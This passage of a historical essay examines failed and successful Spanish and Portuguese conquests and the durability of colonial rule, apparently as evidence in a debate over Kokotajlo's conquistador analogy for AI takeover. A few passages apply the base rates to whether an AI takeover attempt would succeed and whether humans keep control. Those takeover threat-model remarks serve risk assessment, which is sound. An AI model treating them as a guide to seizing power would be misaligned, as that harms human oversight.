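Asked about failed conquistadors at his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Spain made about that many attempts on Florida alone, which then meant most of what is now the south-eastern United States. The table lists the main Spanish and Portuguese expeditions outside the three famous campaigns, including two that succeeded where others had failed.

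| Expedition | Force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | 200 people, 50 horses | driven off |
| Ayllón, Georgia coast, 1526 | 600 colonists | abandoned within weeks; 150 survived |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–28 | more than 250 | withdrew |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 400 landed | four of those who marched inland returned |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1531–35 | several hundred | withdrew |
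| Alvarado, Quito, 1534 | about 500 Spaniards | sold out to Pizarro's partner |
| Soto, Florida and beyond, 1539–43 | 600 men, 300 horses | about half survived; nothing held |
| Montejo's son, Yucatán, 1540–46 | several hundred | took the north |
| Luna, Florida, 1559–61 | 1,500 people, 240 horses | abandoned |
| King Sebastian, Morocco, 1578 | roughly 17,000 or more | army destroyed |
| Ruiz and Veloso, Cambodia, 1596–99 | a little over 100 Spaniards | massacred |
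| Ursúa, Itza kingdom, 1697 | just over 100 in the final assault | took the capital |

Starvation explains only some of these outcomes. The Calusa, a fishing people of south-west Florida, drove Ponce de León out, and according to the Museum of Florida History he later died in Cuba of an arrow wound. Ayllón's colonists fell sick, and he died within weeks. Paar reports in *San Miguel de Gualdape* that some survivors then mutinied, that enslaved Africans set fire to the chief mutineer's house, and that local people killed colonists who tried to steal their food.

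Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the Mexican coast in 1520, left Spain in 1527 with 600 men. He lost many to storms and desertion in the Caribbean and landed near Tampa Bay the next spring. His soldiers marched inland, missed the ships that were supposed to meet them, and built boats to escape. About 80 of them washed up near Galveston, Texas, according to Texas A&M International University. Four of these reached Mexico City in 1536.

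Hernando de Soto's failure is the most informative, because he had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca. The National Park Service's *Hernando de Soto* lists 600 men, 300 horses, bloodhounds and a large store of supplies, which made his army far stronger than the one Pizarro had taken into the Andes. He also tried Pizarro's method, seizing the chief at town after town and demanding food and porters. In October 1540 one such chief, Tascalusa, led him to the walled town of Mabila, in what is now Alabama, where warriors hidden in the houses ambushed the Spaniards, much as Pizarro's men had ambushed the Incas at Cajamarca.

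The Spaniards still won. NCpedia, North Carolina's online encyclopedia, puts the native dead at about 2,500, while most accounts by survivors give about 20 Spanish dead. That is a ratio of more than 100 to 1, although both figures come from the victors. Soto gained nothing from the victory and lost much of his baggage in the fire. He moved on and died of a fever in 1542. The following year, 311 Spaniards escaped down the Mississippi.

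Hernando de Soto's army probably also spread European diseases. Epidemics most likely killed much of the population along his route, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Spanish Exploration*. Yet Spain couldn't hold the region when Tristán de Luna arrived two decades later with 1,500 soldiers and colonists. A hurricane destroyed most of Luna's ships and supplies, so his failure is weak evidence about native strength. It does suggest that an epidemic isn't enough for conquest without an army ready to exploit it.

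### Yucatán, the Itza and the northern frontier

Francisco de Montejo had served under Cortés, but he needed two decades and his son's help to conquer northern Yucatán, where the Maya lived in more than a dozen small states. His second attempt collapsed partly because his soldiers left when they heard about the gold in Peru. His son succeeded after the Xiu, a ruling family that had long feuded with its neighbours, sided with the Spanish.

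Further south, the Itza Maya kept an independent kingdom around a lake in what is now northern Guatemala. Cortés passed through in 1525 but did not try to conquer it. Several later attempts to convert or subdue them failed. In March 1697 Martín de Ursúa built a galley on the lake, and his soldiers used it to storm the island capital in a single morning, more than 175 years after Cortés's brigantines had helped take Tenochtitlan.

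The mostly nomadic peoples of Mexico's dry north, whom the Spaniards called Chichimecas, began raiding the road to the silver mines of Zacatecas in about 1550. For some forty years Spain built forts, sent out patrols and enslaved captives, but the raids continued. Around 1590 Spanish officials gave up on winning the war and began giving the Chichimecas regular supplies of food and clothing in exchange for peace.

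### Morocco and Cambodia

King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco in 1578 with a much larger army than any conquistador had. He also had a disputed throne to exploit, because a deposed sultan marched with him and claimed to have supporters in the country. Sebastian led the army away from the coast in the August heat and met a larger Moroccan force, with cavalry and guns, near Alcácer Quibir. The Moroccans killed him and killed or captured almost all his men. He left no heir, and two years later Philip II of Spain took over Portugal.

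A small group in Cambodia came closer to repeating what Pizarro had done. Spaniards from Manila arrived in 1596 during another succession struggle. Some of them, led by Blas Ruiz and Diogo Veloso, attacked the palace and killed the king, and the next year the two men helped put their own candidate on the throne. In 1599 Malay and Cham soldiers killed both men and most of the other Spaniards there. After two years of influence at court, the Spaniards still didn't have an army of local allies large enough to protect them.

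### How the success rate depends on the count

Kokotajlo counts each empire as one case, while his critics would count each expedition separately. The table shows how much the results differ. In the table, Albuquerque's whole campaign counts as one success, although he also failed at Calicut and Aden.

| What is counted | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Aztec and Inca empires | 2 of 2 | 100% |
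| The two empires, Morocco and Cambodia | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Kokotajlo's three cases and the twelve expeditions above | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| Those fifteen, two earlier voyages by Pizarro and three more attempts on Florida | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Those twenty and five other successes | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Regions under Spanish or Portuguese control in 1600 | 3 or 4 of 8 | 38% or 50% |

Pizarro's earlier voyages belong in a count of attempts because he didn't conquer Peru on the first one. He turned back in 1525, and most of his men abandoned him on the second voyage. As New Histories' *Pizarro’s ‘Line in the Sand,’ and our own lines to cross* retells the story, about 250 people had set out and only 13 agreed to go on. The three extra Florida attempts took place between 1560 and 1563. After they failed, Philip II temporarily stopped trying to settle the area, according to *The Western Invasion*.

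The five other successes are Michoacán in western Mexico (1522), highland Guatemala (1524), the Muisca of Colombia (1537–38), the Florida settlement of St Augustine (1565) and the Philippines (from 1565). A longer search would find more successes and more failures, so neither 25% nor 40% is a measured rate. The eight regions in the last row are central Mexico, the Inca heartland, northern Yucatán, Florida, the Itza kingdom, Morocco, Cambodia and the Chichimeca frontier. Spain held the first three, and also the Chichimeca frontier if a peace that it paid for counts as control.

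The records are biased towards success. Restall argues that conquistadors declared their conquests complete too early because their titles and contracts depended on it. Counts of invasions can also omit the failures. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant half-remembered reading that India had been conquered in 19 of 21 attempts, a figure that must leave out many invading armies that withdrew.

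We should count expeditions to estimate whether one particular AI would succeed, since each expedition was one group's attempt. But to estimate whether humans would stay in control, we should count societies, because a society that beats four invaders and loses to the fifth has still lost. A society can therefore face a high risk even if each expedition against it is likely to fail. If five independent attempts each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%.

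But the attempts weren't independent. If each had a 30% chance of success, eight failures in a row, as Spain had in Florida by 1563, would happen only about 6% of the time. Some targets were harder than others. Failed attempts could make them harder still, so repeated attempts are most dangerous when the defenders learn little from the early ones. When the friar Luis Cáncer tried to found a mission in Florida in 1549, the people there killed him. *The Western Invasion* attributes this to anger over what Narváez and Soto had done.

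Counting societies also gives a small village the same weight as an empire. By the estimates given earlier, the Aztec and Inca empires together had at least 14 million people. Even if the American peoples who held out numbered 3 million, Spain conquered more than 80% of the people it attacked in the Americas. The conquistadors failed often but succeeded where most of the people lived, which is the best reason to take Kokotajlo's reply seriously.

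### Why the empires fell faster than scattered peoples

Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* calls it ironic that the well-organised empires were easier to take over than decentralised peoples. Cortés took 28 months to conquer the Aztecs, and Pizarro reached Cusco in about a year, but the conquest of Yucatán took two decades and the Chichimecas fought for four decades.

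Capturing a ruler gave the Spanish more power in an empire than in a region divided among many leaders. Pizarro could give orders through Atahualpa that people obeyed hundreds of miles away. The chiefs Soto captured could give him porters for only a few days, until he reached the next chief's territory. No Chichimeca leader could surrender on behalf of the others, so a peace with one band left the rest free to raid.

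Empires also had taxes and labour services that a conqueror could take over. Once the Spaniards controlled the Aztec and Inca centres, they could live on food from farmers who already paid tribute. Nomads stored little and had nothing comparable to seize, so defeating them didn't provide resources for the next campaign.

An empire's subjects could also become recruits. Cortés found whole states that wanted the Mexica gone. Luna's men found something similar on a much smaller scale when a detachment of 140 soldiers, looking for food, reached the chiefdom of Coosa in Georgia and joined its chief in a raid on a rebellious province. The alliance helped Coosa, but Coosa could not have provided an army able to conquer the south-east for Spain.

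Wealth may explain part of the difference. Mexico and Peru attracted ships, horses and volunteers because they had gold, and Peru drew soldiers away from Yucatán. Some scattered peoples may have stayed independent because few Spaniards wanted their land enough to keep fighting. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, since the Chichimecas resisted conquest even though they lived along the route to some of the richest silver mines in the world.

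There are exceptions on both sides. The Philippines had no single ruler outside a few Muslim sultanates in the south, yet Spain took much of the lowlands within about a decade. The Muisca had two main rulers and many lesser ones, and fell in about two years. The Calusa, however, had a powerful chief who collected tribute, and Spain never conquered them. The Itza had a king and a capital, but distance and forest protected them until Ursúa brought enough men to the lake.

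Morocco is the most important exception. Its sultan, Abd al-Malik, was already ill and died during the battle. His attendants hid his death, his army won, and his brother succeeded him at once. Losing a ruler does much less damage when the army can win without him and a successor is ready. The Moroccans also had guns and horses, and they had been fighting the Portuguese for more than 160 years. Centralisation seems to have helped invaders mainly where they could already win open battles. When the two sides were more evenly matched, it helped the defenders assemble an army.

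### What the failures do to the argument

Cortés's success shows that a takeover of this kind is possible, however many other expeditions failed, but the failures matter for estimating how likely it is. Even if we count only the Aztec and Inca empires, both of which fell, the record is weak evidence for a high success rate, because two independent attempts with a 30% chance each would both succeed 9% of the time.

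The failures also weaken Kokotajlo's claim that three successes are too many to put down to luck. If 20 expeditions each had a one-in-four chance, we would expect about five to succeed. Luck alone still doesn't explain why the successes included the conquests of the two largest empires in the Americas, but the weaknesses of those empires might.

Of Kokotajlo's explanations, the failed expeditions most weaken the one based on experience. Narváez had helped to conquer Cuba, Montejo had sailed with Cortés, and Alvarado had fought in Mexico and Guatemala before he failed in Quito. Soto had more than three times as many men as Pizarro had at Cajamarca and nearly five times as many horses, and he had seen Pizarro's method work. Soto's failure must have been due mostly to the places he invaded, or to bad luck.

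## Why Spanish rule lasted three centuries

Hernando de Soto won his battles in the south-east of North America but held no territory afterwards. Spain held central Mexico and highland Peru until the 1820s, although it stationed very few soldiers there. The table gives some of the troop numbers that *A Stakeholder Empire* (Grafe and Irigoin, 2008) takes from military historians. New Spain was the viceroyalty that governed Mexico, and Upper Peru is now Bolivia.

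| Place | Date | Regular troops |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 1760 | 1,700 |
| Veracruz, Mexico's main port | 1760 | 1,000 |
| Acapulco, its Pacific port | 1760 | 65 |
| Callao, the port of Lima | from 1615 | 500 on paper, usually fewer |
| All of New Spain | 1771 | 6,196 |
| Peru and Upper Peru | 1771 | 1,362 |
| All of Spanish America | 1771 | 45,000 |

New Spain had about 5.8 million people by 1800, or roughly 940 for each regular soldier it had in 1771. Most of those soldiers were there to keep out other Europeans and served far from the densely populated areas. Mexico City's garrison mainly guarded the viceroy, the treasury and the prisons.

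There were also local militias, with about 13,000 men in New Spain in 1766, but people were reluctant to join and many units were poorly equipped. When the British attacked the Peruvian port of Paita in the early 1740s, the defenders ran out of shot and loaded their cannon with silver pesos.

Spain had few soldiers in the colonies, but officials still flogged and jailed people and forced them to work in mines, and settlers had weapons of their own. Even so, an alliance of native peoples could have overwhelmed the settlers in most places, at least in the sixteenth century. To explain why none did, historians have pointed to epidemics, native lords, law courts, the Church, rewards for allies, bans on weapons, Spanish settlement, and the Crown's skill in managing rival groups.

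### Governing through lords and town councils

After 1521 the Crown had little idea how many people it ruled or what they owned. In *Fiscal legibility and state development*, Garfias and Sellars (2024) argue that rulers in this position often resort to indirect rule, leaving local elites to govern for them. In Mexico the Crown did this mainly through the encomienda, which granted a Spaniard, called an encomendero, the tribute and labour of particular native communities. In return the encomendero had to defend the area and see that its people became Christians.

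The encomendero usually got his tribute from the local lord, who had previously collected it for the Aztecs. A farmer could therefore go on giving tribute to the same lord after the conquest, although the goods ended up with someone else. The lord kept his land, servants and rank as long as he delivered the tribute. If he refused, the Spaniards could usually find a relative who wanted his position.

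From the mid-sixteenth century, native towns also had Spanish-style councils, which noble families dominated. The councils collected tribute, organised labour and judged minor crimes. In Peru in the 1570s, the viceroy Francisco de Toledo forced well over a million people to move into new towns, where officials and priests could count them more easily. The kurakas had to supply workers from these towns for the silver mines.

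The Spaniards didn't need precise control to collect tribute and workers. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk argued that conquerors who don't speak the language and have no informal ties to the people they rule have only rough control, so running the state should cost them more and bring in less. But in the eighteenth century, according to Grafe and Irigoin, collection took up only 6–9% of what the American treasuries spent, although this leaves out the unpaid work of native officials.

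Indirect rule also fragmented native politics. Each town dealt with the viceroy separately, and many spent their energy on breaking away from a neighbouring town that claimed authority over them. No native leader could call up armies from dozens of provinces, as the rulers of Tenochtitlan and Cusco once had. The system's weakness was that a lord who could collect tribute for the Spaniards could also raise men against them.

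### Population loss and the end of the encomienda

In the 1540s the encomenderos were as dangerous to the Crown as its native subjects. When the New Laws of 1542 limited their grants, those in Peru rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's brother, and killed the viceroy. The king gave up much of the reform, but the Crown still wanted to replace encomenderos with corregidores, royal officials who collected tribute for the king and answered to his government. This was a move from indirect to direct rule, although corregidores still relied on native lords and councils.

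Garfias and Sellars (2017), in *From Conquest to Centralization*, tested whether the collapse of Mexico's population made the change possible. They expected that fewer people and weaker communities would make revolt less likely, so the Crown would have less need of an armed Spaniard in each district. They also expected the collapse to weaken the encomenderos. Tribute was a tax on each household, so an encomendero whose people died would have less reason to fight the Crown and less money to do it with.

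They took their data from the historian Peter Gerhard's guides to colonial Mexico, which give population estimates and the history of each encomienda. For 158 districts, they recorded the population and the share of encomiendas that the Crown had taken over, at up to four dates between 1550 and 1645. They compared changes within each district, after allowing for the trend that all districts shared. The Crown took over encomiendas faster in districts where the population fell faster. They estimate that halving a district's population raised the Crown's share by about 6 percentage points, and that a 90% fall raised it by about 21 points.

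The cause could also run the other way, because a brutal encomendero might have worked people to death. Garfias and Sellars therefore used the weather to isolate losses that no encomendero had caused. Outbreaks of cocoliztli, the pestilence that caused many of the later deaths, tended to follow a severe drought that ended in heavy rain. Tree rings show which districts had this weather just before a known outbreak. When Garfias and Sellars used this weather pattern to predict population loss in 114 districts, the effect was about three times as large. Halving the population raised the Crown's share by 18 to 24 percentage points.

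This method doesn't require knowing which germ caused cocoliztli. But it is valid only if the weather affected the form of government solely by reducing the population. A long drought could also have weakened encomenderos directly by ruining their harvests, in which case the method would exaggerate the effect of the deaths. The first estimate doesn't have this problem, and it shows an effect in the same direction.

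The study shows fairly convincingly that mass death helped the Crown take power from Spanish settlers, but it is weaker evidence about why native people didn't expel the Spaniards. In Yucatán, where the native population stayed relatively dense and the risk of revolt remained high, the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century. Spanish rule lasted there too, so population loss affected how the Spaniards governed more than whether they could govern.

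In a later summary of their work, Garfias and Sellars suggest that colonial rule might have been very different if native populations had survived. That is plausible for the first century, when epidemics killed leaders and broke up communities. But the native population of Mexico began to recover in the seventeenth century and had probably more than tripled by 1800. Spain ruled this growing population for more than 150 years without a large army.

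### Lawsuits against landowners and officials

In 1592 the viceroy of New Spain opened a General Indian Court in Mexico City. Every native taxpayer paid half a real (a sixteenth of a silver peso) a year towards it and could use its judges and lawyers without paying fees. In *Justice by Insurance* (1983), Borah compared the levy to an insurance premium, because everyone paid and only those with a legal problem drew on the fund.

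Villagers used the court with some skill. Around 1640 a delegation from San Miguel Mesquitic, in the north, travelled for two weeks to complain that a Spaniard was taking their communal land. They arrived knowing which lawyer they wanted and which earlier case supported theirs.

In Borah's sample of cases from August and September 1784, about 43% concerned property, including land, inheritance and licences. Another 38% were other complaints against Spaniards, mostly officials who had abused their power, and the remaining 19% were disputes among native people. Carrillo, in *Woodrow Borah, Justice by Insurance*, calls the reliance on two months of records the weakest part of Borah's book. Carrillo adds that many records don't give the outcome, that claimants often dropped their cases, and that officers of the court demanded illegal fees.

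The Crown heard these complaints because it couldn't easily watch its officials from Madrid or even Mexico City, and because it didn't want settlers to become a landed aristocracy. Franco-Vivanco (2021) argues in *Justice as Checks and Balances* that the court let the Crown use native villages to keep both groups in check. If so, villagers should have won more often when a case threatened to strengthen local elites. Franco-Vivanco found that summaries of more than 30,000 claims generally fitted this pattern, but the test relied partly on whether a summary used the language of protection. A viceroy's order to protect a village also didn't guarantee that anyone there would obey it.

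Lawsuits may have prevented some revolts because suing was much safer than rebelling. A village that sued also directed its anger at one landowner or official and treated the king as the person who could put things right. Villages that sued one another over boundaries were less likely to join forces. The size of this effect is very hard to measure because nobody can count the revolts that didn't happen. The courts didn't prevent every revolt, since village uprisings became common in the eighteenth century while the Indian Court was still open.

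### Privileges, weapons and conversion

Tlaxcala's rulers were among the few who could claim that Spain owed them something, and they got part of what they wanted. The Crown didn't grant Tlaxcala to an encomendero, and it let the Tlaxcalans keep their own government. In 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle on the northern frontier, where Spain was trying to pacify the Chichimecas. In return they received noble status, freedom from tribute, and the right to ride horses and carry weapons.

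The rights to carry a sword and ride a horse were valuable because Spanish law denied them to most native people. The bans kept cavalry and firearms out of most villages, although officials couldn't enforce them everywhere. They also gave the Crown a cheap way to reward native lords, who asked for licences exempting them. Lords who held a licence had a reason to want Spanish rule to survive, because they could lose the privilege if it ended.

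Conversion worked more slowly. Friars taught the sons of lords, removed the native priests who might have led resistance, and put a Christian priest in or near most large towns. These Christian priests heard confessions and often knew when trouble was coming. Many communities made the new religion their own, with patron saints and brotherhoods that owned land and paid for festivals. By the eighteenth century, most rebels in central Mexico and the Andes were Christians who attacked officials and taxes rather than the faith. Christianity made it harder to reject the king outright, but people could still use it to condemn his officials.

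Spanish settlement changed the balance of numbers. The first conquistadors had children with native women, some of them from ruling families, and more Spaniards kept arriving. By rough estimates for about 1800, New Spain had 1.1 million people whom officials classed as Spanish, 1.3 million of mixed ancestry and 3.7 million native people. Almost all the Spaniards were creoles, people of Spanish descent born in America. The Portuguese never settled in Asia in anything like these numbers. An enemy could drive them out of a port by defeating a garrison and a fleet, but by 1800 nobody could have driven the Spaniards out of Mexico without expelling a large part of its population.

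### What the settlers gained from the empire

The creoles were numerous and well armed enough to have ended Spanish rule much earlier. Grafe and Irigoin argue that the creoles stayed loyal because they had a large stake in Spanish rule. The two reclassified the spending in eighteenth-century treasury accounts from Mexico, Peru, Chile and the River Plate to find out who received the money.

Little of the tax revenue raised in Spanish America went to Spain. Transfers to Madrid fell from about a tenth of spending around 1730 to about a twentieth by the 1780s. About a third moved between treasury districts in America, usually through private merchants, who could buy goods with the money, sell them when they arrived, and keep the profit. The Crown also sold offices to creoles, and merchant guilds lent it money in exchange for the right to collect taxes. In New Spain, landowners and merchants served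 as unpaid agents of the main criminal tribunal, which mostly pursued thieves and bandits.

Grafe and Irigoin call this a stakeholder empire. Because many groups had their own privileges and courts, the Crown could act as judge when they clashed. Villages needed the Crown's help against landowners, and creole merchants needed it against competitors from Spain. Each group could hope to win better terms from the king and risked losing its privileges if another group replaced him.

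Grafe and Irigoin admit that their account of how Spain enforced its rule is "largely conjecture". Their evidence is strongest for merchants and officials. Native communities had a much worse stake in the empire, since colonial treasuries emptied the communities' savings funds by borrowing from them. Treasury accounts also leave out most of the burden that forced labour placed on workers. The theory therefore explains creole loyalty better than native obedience. Creole loyalty did help to enforce native obedience, though, because creoles commanded most of the militias that put down revolts.

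### Why Manco Inca lost support

Manco Inca rebelled in 1536, before most of these arrangements existed. Peru had no Indian court, few Andeans were Christians, and the Spanish population was tiny. Manco could still raise an enormous army, so population loss can't be the main reason he failed.

The main obstacle to restoring Inca rule was that many of the peoples the Incas had conquered didn't want them back. Some groups also had personal ties to the Spaniards. Francisco Pizarro had two children with Quispe Sisa, a daughter of Huayna Capac, and when the Incas attacked Lima, Quispe Sisa's mother sent warriors from the northern highlands to help him.

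After the siege of Cusco, Manco had less and less to offer supporters. In 1537 Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's former partner, crowned Manco's brother Paullu, so Inca nobles could now serve an Inca ruler and keep their estates without following Manco into the forest. Manco then attacked the Huanca for helping the Spaniards and had the idol from their main shrine thrown into a river, which gave them another reason to want him defeated.

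Manco's followers became better at fighting the Spanish way even as his support shrank. Kim MacQuarrie told Wiener that renegade Spaniards taught the Incas at Vilcabamba to ride and to fire guns. Some of these Spaniards murdered Manco in the mid-1540s, hoping for a pardon. His son Sayri Túpac left Vilcabamba in the 1550s in return for a rich estate near Cusco. Another son, Titu Cusi, negotiated with the Spanish for years and accepted baptism. By the time Toledo attacked in 1572, few Andeans outside Vilcabamba were willing to fight for it.

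### The Mixtón War

The Caxcanes and their neighbours in western Mexico rebelled in 1540, about a decade after a brutal Spanish conquest. They fortified steep hilltops where horses were little use and beat several Spanish forces. Pedro de Alvarado came to help the Spaniards in 1541 and died after a horse fell on him during a retreat. That September the rebels attacked Guadalajara.

The viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, then marched north with several hundred Spaniards and perhaps 30,000 or more native troops from central and western Mexico, including Tlaxcalans and Mexica. To win over their lords, he allowed them to ride horses and carry Spanish weapons. One lord, Francisco de Sandoval Acacitli of Chalco, led his own men and had the campaign recorded. By early 1542 Mendoza had taken the main strongholds, and the Spaniards enslaved many of the survivors.

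These events count against depopulation as the main explanation. Central Mexico had suffered smallpox in 1520, but not yet the far deadlier epidemic of 1545. Local lords could still raise armies much larger than the Spaniards' own, and they sent them to fight for the viceroy. Many saw the northerners as barbarians, and victory offered them captives, loot and higher rank. But Garfias and Sellars point out that earlier population losses and the repression after the revolt made another large rising in the region less likely.

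Mendoza took a considerable risk by arming so many people. If the lords of Tlaxcala, Texcoco and Chalco had turned on him together, he would probably have lost Mexico, but the rivalries that had kept Cortés's allies apart still divided them.

### Túpac Amaru II

Spanish rule faced its hardest test in 1780. The native population of the Andes had been growing since its low point around 1720, although it was still far smaller than in 1532. Corregidores were forcing villagers to buy goods at inflated prices, and the Crown had recently raised the sales tax from 4% to 6%.

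José Gabriel Condorcanqui, a kuraka south of Cusco, claimed descent from Túpac Amaru, the last ruler of Vilcabamba, and took his name. He had already tried the courts, spending months in Lima in the late 1770s asking the authorities to recognise his descent and to free his people from work in the silver mines, but he got neither.

On 4 November 1780 Túpac Amaru seized the local corregidor, Antonio de Arriaga, and made him write letters calling for money and weapons. Six days later he had Arriaga hanged in front of a large crowd. He claimed to be acting on the king's orders, and he appealed to creoles and people of mixed ancestry as well as native Andeans. On 18 November his forces defeated a militia from Cusco at Sangarará, where hundreds of people died in and around a burning church. Many creoles concluded that the rebels meant to kill them, and the bishop of Cusco excommunicated Túpac Amaru.

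Túpac Amaru reached Cusco at the end of December with tens of thousands of followers but failed to take it. The city's Inca nobles had held Spanish titles for two centuries, and many thought he was a provincial impostor. Another kuraka, Mateo Pumacahua, led thousands of native troops against him. In the spring a royal army of more than 15,000 men, most of them native, marched into the rebel provinces. It captured Túpac Amaru in April, and the authorities executed him in Cusco on 18 May 1781.

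His cousin Diego Cristóbal continued the revolt, while Aymara rebels under Túpac Katari besieged La Paz for months. Diego Cristóbal accepted a pardon in early 1782, but the authorities executed him in 1783. A common estimate is that about 100,000 people died, though nobody kept a count.

The revolt was so large partly because the population had recovered, as Garfias and Sellars's theory would predict. It failed for reasons similar to those that had defeated Manco. Lords with privileges to protect fought for the king, the Church condemned the rebels, and creoles who disliked the new taxes feared a native victory more. The Crown also made concessions. It banned the forced sales, replaced the corregidores and gave Cusco its own high court, but it banned Inca dress and plays about the Incas.

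### How often people rebelled

The siege of Cusco and the many smaller revolts are hard to reconcile with Grafe and Irigoin's claim that there were nearly no direct challenges to Spanish rule from within. The historian William Taylor studied 142 village uprisings that took place in central and southern Mexico between 1680 and 1811. Another historian, Steve Stern, found that Andean people rebelled more than a hundred times between 1720 and 1790.

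Most of these revolts involved one village and lasted a few days at most. People attacked a tax collector or a priest, and the authorities punished a few leaders but often gave way on part of the complaint. In 1988 the economic historian John Coatsworth compared lists of rural revolts across Latin America. In such lists, revolts become more frequent in the eighteenth century, although better records may explain part of the rise. The lists are also hard to interpret because a tax riot and a war that kills tens of thousands each count as one event. They do show that native people often resisted Spanish officials, but seldom in many places at once.

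Divisions among elites seem to have affected which revolts grew. In *When State Building Backfires*, Garfias and Sellars (2018) compared records of drought, tax reform and rebellion in Mexico from the late eighteenth century to the war of independence. Drought led to uprisings, and they argue that revolts were more likely to start and spread where the Crown's attempts to centralise taxation had divided local and national elites. The people who normally kept order had less reason to help a government that was taking their share of the revenue. If so, the stakeholder system had kept revolts small, and the Crown's reforms were weakening it.

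### The crisis of 1808 and independence

The breakdown of Spanish rule began with the monarchy. In 1808 Napoleon invaded Spain, forced the king to abdicate, held him prisoner in France and gave the throne to his own brother. Every group in Spanish America had appealed to the king as judge. Officials and creoles there agreed that the new king was illegitimate, but not on who should govern instead.

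In September 1810 a creole priest, Miguel Hidalgo, began a revolt in Mexico that drew tens of thousands of native and mixed-ancestry followers. After they killed hundreds of Spaniards and creoles in the mining city of Guanajuato, most wealthy creoles sided with the government, much as creoles in Peru had in 1780. Mexico became independent only in 1821, after liberals took power in Spain and alarmed the Church and the army. Agustín de Iturbide, a creole officer who had spent years fighting the revolt, made a deal with the remaining rebels and turned against Spain.

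Many Peruvian creoles remembered Túpac Amaru II's rebellion and were slow to break away from Spain. Mateo Pumacahua, who had helped defeat him, joined a revolt in Cusco in 1814, and the royal authorities executed him the next year. Armies from other parts of South America did much of the fighting that ended Spanish rule in Peru. They won the decisive battle at Ayacucho in December 1824.

Native people fought on both sides of the wars of independence, but their states were not restored. In 1816 Manuel Belgrano, a leader of the revolution in Argentina, proposed putting an Inca on the throne of a new South American kingdom, but the proposal failed. In 1825 Simón Bolívar abolished the hereditary authority of the kurakas. Tlaxcala became a territory of the Mexican republic. The General Indian Court had closed by then, and later governments broke up much of the communal land it had helped villages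 defend.

The end of Spain's empire therefore did not reverse the conquest. The king lost Mexico and Peru after about three centuries, but people of Spanish descent kept most of the land and the high offices, and Spanish remained the language of government. If Gonzalo Pizarro had won his war against the Crown in the 1540s, Spain would have lost Peru within 20 years of Cajamarca, but conquistadors would still have ruled the Andeans.

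## Where Iberian control was reversed

Mexico and Peru never returned to native rule, but people elsewhere took back land and ports that the Spanish or Portuguese had seized. In the seventeenth century, a shah of Persia allied with one group of Europeans against another and won, though Kokotajlo had wondered why no local ruler had done so. Two other rulers tried it in the same century, with mixed results.

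### Hormuz and the shah's missing navy

Shah Abbas I of Persia claimed Hormuz through the khan of Lar, on the nearby mainland. According to Lorimer's *Gazetteer of the Persian Gulf* (1915), the khan said the island had paid Lar tribute before Albuquerque came. Abbas was also quarrelling with the Portuguese over the silk trade, and a victory over the Ottomans in 1618 had freed his army. But without a navy, he couldn't reach the island.

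The English East India Company, which had its own warships, hesitated to help him because England was at peace with Spain, whose king also ruled Portugal. But the Persians could stop the company from buying silk, and in January 1622 its agents agreed to fight in return for a share of the plunder and of future customs duties.

Hormuz had very little fresh water and imported much of its supply from the neighbouring island of Qeshm. The allies captured the Portuguese fort on Qeshm first. In February about 3,000 Persian soldiers landed on Hormuz and marched on the city. According to *The End of Portuguese Dominance in the Persian Gulf*, English ships protected the landing. The English then attacked the Portuguese ships under the fortress while the Persians dug mines beneath its walls. The garrison of about 1,000 surrendered in late April.

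The company had five warships and four smaller vessels, but far too few men to storm a fortress. The Portuguese had kept Hormuz for a century because no neighbour had both a strong army and a strong fleet. They later sent warships to retake the island and fought an inconclusive battle against the English and Dutch nearby in 1625, but never recovered it.

### Malacca, Ceylon and the Dutch

The Dutch did much more damage to the Portuguese than the English did. They were fighting Spain for independence, and Spain and Portugal shared a king from 1580 to 1640, so during those years the Dutch treated Portuguese ports as enemy territory. Their East India Company, founded in 1602, could make war and sign treaties on its own authority. Sharman quotes a seventeenth-century English observer who thought the company could send out forty or fifty warships and 30,000 soldiers.

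Portugal was meanwhile struggling to build ships. Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus, writing in Black's *Global Military Transformations 1450-1800*, give deforestation in southern Portugal as one cause. After 1550 Portugal sent far fewer European-built warships to Asia, and around the end of the century its shipyards in India also had difficulties. Albuquerque's successors were losing the advantage at sea that had made his conquests possible.

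After Albuquerque drove out the sultan of Malacca, the sultan's family founded a new sultanate at Johor, further south on the same peninsula. Johor and its allies besieged Malacca in 1551 but failed to take it. In 1568 the sultan of Aceh attacked with 15,000 men, 300 ships and 400 Ottoman gunners, but this time Johor sided with the Portuguese because it feared Aceh more. Johor besieged Malacca again in 1606, with Dutch help, but a Portuguese fleet arrived in time to save the city.

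The Dutch and Johor tried again to take Malacca in August 1640. Dutch ships blockaded the port, while Johor supplied boats, labourers and soldiers. Hunger and disease weakened both sides, and the besiegers lost more than 1,000 men before the Dutch stormed the fortress in January 1641. Johor was rid of the Portuguese but didn't get Malacca back. Apart from periods of British occupation, the Dutch kept the city until 1825.

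In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the Portuguese ruled a large territory as well as ports. The king of Kotte, in the south-west, had converted to Christianity and left his kingdom to the Portuguese crown when he died in 1597. The kingdom of Kandy, in the central mountains, stayed independent. The Portuguese invaded it several times with armies mostly of local soldiers, called lascarins. During an invasion in 1630, many lascarins changed sides, and the Portuguese governor died in the fighting. In March 1638, King Rajasinha II of Kandy destroyed another army, of about 1,000 Portuguese and several thousand local troops, at Gannoruwa.

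Lascarins who wanted to desert the Portuguese could join Kandy, a strong independent kingdom nearby. Native soldiers were just as important to the Spaniards in Mexico, but after 1521 they had no such kingdom to join.

Rajasinha could win in the mountains, but he couldn't take coastal forts that received supplies by sea. In May 1638 he made a treaty with the Dutch, promising to pay their costs and sell them his cinnamon. The king's copy, but not the Dutch one, let the Dutch garrison captured forts only if he wanted them there. The Dutch took Colombo in 1656 and Jaffna in 1658, then kept most of the forts, saying he hadn't paid what he owed. They were harder to remove than the Portuguese. In 1766 they forced Kandy to give up its remaining coast, and in 1815 the British conquered the kingdom itself.

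### Oman builds a fleet

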